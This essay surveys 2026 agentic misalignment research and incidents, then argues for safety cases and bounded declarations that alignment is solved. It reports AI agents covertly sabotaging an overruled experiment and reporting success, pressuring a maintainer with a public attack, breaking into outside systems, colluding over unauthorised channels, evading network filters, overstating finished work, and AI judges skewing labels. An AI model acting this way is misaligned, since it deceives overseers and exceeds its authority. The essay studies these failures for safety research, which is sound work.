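Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, went looking for new failures in newer models. In one simulation, an agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, and the project leader has overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced the data that the experiment needed with zeros, let it run and reported success. It interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. No Claude model hid any interference, although Opus 4.6 interfered openly in 13 of 20 runs. (Twenty clean runs are still compatible with a true rate of about 14%.)

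Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. That difference is too small to mean much, but the seven runs show that a model can write that it might be in a test and still behave badly.

Claude models did worse at a much more routine task. Lynch and colleagues gave them transcripts in which an AI had refused its operator's instructions, for example to help maintain a mass surveillance system, and asked whether the AI had complied. The correct label was plainly "non-compliant". When the prompt said that developers would use the label to train future models not to refuse, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When the prompt reversed the consequence, the error rate fell to 3.3%. A stricter definition of compliance raised Opus 4.8's accuracy to 92.2%.

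This matters for the zero because automated audits also depend on an AI judge. Lynch and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own auditing agent when they asked it to finish with a label. A judge that changes its verdict depending on how people will use that verdict can make another model look better aligned than it is.

The researchers searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so the failure rates they found are not estimates of how often agents misbehave in real use. They also chose the transcripts for the labelling task from situations that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, which makes comparisons between companies unfair.

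### The incidents of summer 2026

By then there were also real cases. Lynch and colleagues describe one that is fairly close to blackmail. An agent running on OpenClaw, a program that gives AI models broad control of a computer, submitted code to the charting library matplotlib. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

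Between July and September, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed unauthorised actions by their own agents. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test scored them. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent got round a network filter during training and consulted an outside chatbot.

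All of this is consistent with Leike's figure, which was for Anthropic's models in particular tests that contain no break-ins. But the attack on Hugging Face is a clear example of agentic misalignment if the term means harmful acts in pursuit of a goal, and it would have surprised a reader who had heard that the problem was at zero.

It is less clear whether the breaches at Anthropic belong to the same problem. Lynch and colleagues distinguish an ordinary mistake from a case in which a model understands that it is acting against its operator's wishes and continues anyway. An agent told to attack a simulated company may have made a mistake if it reaches a real one because somebody misconfigured the test. It is harder to call it a mistake when agents communicate through a channel they were not supposed to have.

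The causes probably differ too. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail because safety training had left a gap, and the models fell back on what they had learned from stories about AI. In one scenario, Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI had a name other than Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, describes a different failure in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. On difficult tasks, agents sometimes use passwords or keys they shouldn't, delete files or cross security boundaries to succeed. He suspects this comes from training that rewards work for looking successful.

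If he is right, fixing the first failure would do little to fix the second. Kutasov and colleagues likewise don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating. The name "agentic misalignment" covers both failures, but the tests measured only one. A narrower claim about "blackmail and sabotage in three families of scenario" would have needed no correction in July.

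### Is alignment solved?

The larger dispute has the same difficulty of scope. Garriga-Alonso calls alignment "solved for models in the current paradigm" and places the remaining risk in future models. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, he argues that AI systems mostly misbehave when their instructions are unclear about what people want. He cites an experiment on insider trading in which a firm instruction against it brought the rate close to 0%. He also argues that models are not yet clever enough to hide a plot in their written reasoning and that nobody has found one there, so he sees no reason to expect them to suddenly start plotting. He thinks developers could then use each aligned model to help align the next.

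In the debate *Will we get alignment by default?*, Garriga-Alonso's opponent replies that people may get only one chance and that current methods are too weak to scale. Garriga-Alonso described today's AIs as nice and somewhat naive before the attack on Hugging Face. The attack fits badly with that description, though it was not an attempt to take over the world.

According to Transformer, David Dalrymple has also lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction, from 40–50% to 5–8%. The new figure assumes no further progress on alignment. He found current models more aligned than he had expected.

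Greenblatt disputes the claim about present models. In his experience, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 often report long tasks as finished when they aren't, play down problems and sometimes cheat. Their reports can also mislead other AIs that review the work. He doesn't think they are deliberately sabotaging anything. His experience is not typical, because he gives them unusually hard tasks that are often difficult to check. But alignment research, which Leike hopes to hand over to AI, is also hard and often difficult to check.

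Hubinger agrees with Garriga-Alonso about the present situation but disagrees about what it shows. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he considers three ways training could produce a dangerously misaligned model and gives the probability he assigned to each in early 2024.

| Source of misalignment | Chance of catastrophe | His view in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text | 5–10% | Now 1–5%, because larger models have not become agents with goals of their own |
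| Training that brings out a bad "persona" from that text | 10–15% | Researchers have met only cases that are easy to detect |
| Long-term tasks in the real world, such as running a business | 20–25% | Developers have hardly begun such training |

He worries most about the last of these. Training an agent to make money over many months rewards it for gathering resources and avoiding interference. If it also acquires goals its makers didn't intend, it has a reason to behave well until nobody can change those goals. Today's models have barely had this kind of training, so their good behaviour is weak evidence about its effects. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control.

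The main question is whether success with behaviour people can check predicts success with behaviour they can't. Garriga-Alonso thinks it largely does, because each step from one model to the next is small. Leike and Hubinger expect the problem to change once models do things people no longer understand, and Greenblatt told Transformer that many methods start to break down when models become far superhuman. Tests of current models can't settle this directly.

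### Moving the goalposts

People who think alignment is going well sometimes accuse pessimists of moving the goalposts. Much of that argument goes back to Matthew Barnett's 2023 post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, which discussed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that had long warned about superintelligence. MIRI researchers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, had often stressed how hard it is to specify what people value. Soares illustrated this with the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which floods a workshop because its only instruction is to fill a cauldron.

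Barnett argued that GPT-4 had come close to removing this difficulty. Anyone could describe an outcome to it and get a judgement about as sensible as an ordinary person's, for example that a flooded workshop is bad. He thought MIRI's researchers should acknowledge that an important part of the problem was easier than they had suggested.

Yudkowsky and others replied that they had always expected a clever AI to *understand* human values, and that the hard part was making it act on them. Barnett had anticipated this answer and argued that, whatever the AI itself wanted, people now had a usable way to tell good outcomes from bad ones before anyone had built a superintelligence. Critics responded that a way of judging outcomes that works well on familiar cases may fail when a much more capable system searches for whatever will pass.

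Both sides could quote old essays in support because the essays had not specified what result would show the problem was solved. Barnett has a good case that some of the old examples were about specifying values, but his critics also have a good case that solving this would not have made superintelligence safe. Part of a problem can be solved while the rest stays open, so listing the parts in advance would have helped.

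Developers can also change the criteria, by narrowing a problem until it fits a test they already pass. Greenblatt's post is a useful model for avoiding both kinds of change. He gives a 70% chance that the overselling and cheating he describes will be much less of a problem within a year, and a 45% chance that they will be almost gone. He specifies how difficult the tasks must be to do and to check, so readers will be able to tell in 2027 whether he was wrong. He also expects similar behaviour to persist on tasks where even human experts disagree about the answer.

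### Safety cases

Engineers make claims of this kind in a standard form called a *safety case*, which British regulators have long required for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. A safety case states a claim about a particular system in a particular use, breaks the claim into steps, and gives evidence for each. A good one also lists the findings that would defeat the claim.

Suppose a company claims that its office agent will take a harmful, unauthorised action in at most one task in ten million. The company argues that the agent attempts such an action once in 100,000 tasks and that a monitoring program misses one attempt in 100.

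| Step in the argument | Evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent attempts a harmful act once in 100,000 tasks | Tests based on recent real tasks, most of them unlike the training data | A higher rate in a new kind of task, or signs that the agent behaves differently in tests |
| The monitor misses one attempt in 100 | Staff stage harmful acts and count how many the monitor catches | The monitor tends to fail on the same tasks as the agent |
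| An act that gets through does limited damage | Limits on the agent's accounts, spending and network access | An agent reaches a system outside those limits |

The last column is useful because it commits the company before it knows the results. If an agent got past a network filter, the company could not dismiss it as a minor technical fault and keep the claim. The table also shows which step an incident has damaged.

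In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for training. A case that covers only release comes too late for harm during training, as in the incident that month in which an agent got past a filter. But a case for training is harder to write. The model doesn't exist yet, so the developer can't test it and has to argue from earlier models and from predictions about what the training will do.

Hubinger expects the best evidence of this sort to come from *model organisms*, models that researchers deliberately misalign to study them. Because the researchers know what is wrong with such a model, they can check whether a training method corrects the problem or merely hides it. If a method worked on many of these models, a developer would have some reason to trust it on a new one. The inference would fail if misalignment that arises by itself differs from the kind researchers create.

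### Who should judge

Developers hold most of the evidence and earn money from a favourable verdict. Greenblatt found Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 much less well aligned than he would have expected from Anthropic's published assessments. He attributes some of the difference to his unusual tasks and some to Anthropic relying too heavily on its own metrics and experience. He suspects commercial incentives or other biases may explain part of the rest, though none of these explanations requires anybody to lie.

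For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts from government, business, universities and civil society, and 166 took part in late 2024. Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone and that outsiders should be able to verify them. They also saw a risk that companies would underestimate dangers, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. Most wanted companies to announce publicly when they crossed one, but participants disagreed about what a company should do next. Participants weren't asked directly whether thresholds are a good idea, so the results may overstate support for them.

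Outside reviewers can also be biased. Garriga-Alonso points out that people who work on a problem have an incentive to exaggerate it, because their jobs depend on it. An AI safety organisation may therefore be slow to accept that a problem is solved, just as a developer may be too quick. A panel should include people who gain nothing from either answer, such as engineers from other industries.

An independent review also achieves little if the reviewer doesn't check the work properly. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. The company acting as independent adviser had approved the work without checking it properly.

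Reviewers of an AI safety case would need access to the model and to the tests it failed, enough time to run their own tests, and the right to publish a disagreement. The developer should not be able to choose a more lenient reviewer next time. METR's dispute with Anthropic over the threshold for automated research shows that outside reviewers can reach a different conclusion from the company even when both have looked at the same models.

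### The parts of a declaration

A sound declaration needs six parts, each guarding against a way claims have gone wrong. The example continues the invented case of the office agent.

| Part | What goes wrong without it | What the company could declare |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A zero in three kinds of scenario sounds like a zero everywhere | One named version of the model, doing office work, with no cybersecurity tasks |
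| Limit | Nobody can tell how much residual harm the company accepts | One harmful, unauthorised act in ten million tasks, and ten a year in total |
| Evidence | A model that has practised for the test looks as good as one that hasn't | The full safety case, including failed tests and how closely the training data resembled the tests |
| Independent review | The company marks its own work | A published verdict from reviewers whom the company did not choose |
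| Expiry date | The claim outlives the conditions under which it was true | Six months, or the release of a new version if that comes sooner |
| Conditions for reopening | The company can explain away each new incident | Any break-in to an outside system, more than 100 million tasks a year, or a monitor that misses more than one attempt in 100 |

The limit on use follows from the other numbers. At one harmful act in ten million tasks, the company reaches the second limit, ten harmful acts a year, at 100 million tasks a year. Further growth in use would break that limit even if the agent stayed just as reliable.

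An expiry date forces the company to look again even when all seems well. A condition for reopening works only if somebody notices the event that triggers it, and an agent that hides its actions may leave nothing to notice. Health officials could certify the end of smallpox after two years without a case because an outbreak would have been conspicuous. Six months without a known incident is weaker evidence about an AI agent, so the review at the end of that period should include new tests that the developer has not seen.

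The right interval depends on how quickly the conditions change. Six months may be too long for protection against attackers and needlessly short for a calculator with fixed rules. No interval makes sense yet for the alignment of superintelligence, because nobody can fill in the row for evidence. In Carlsmith's sense, people could solve the problem and still lose control soon afterwards, so anyone declaring it solved in that sense would have to state prominently that the declaration guarantees nothing about the following year.
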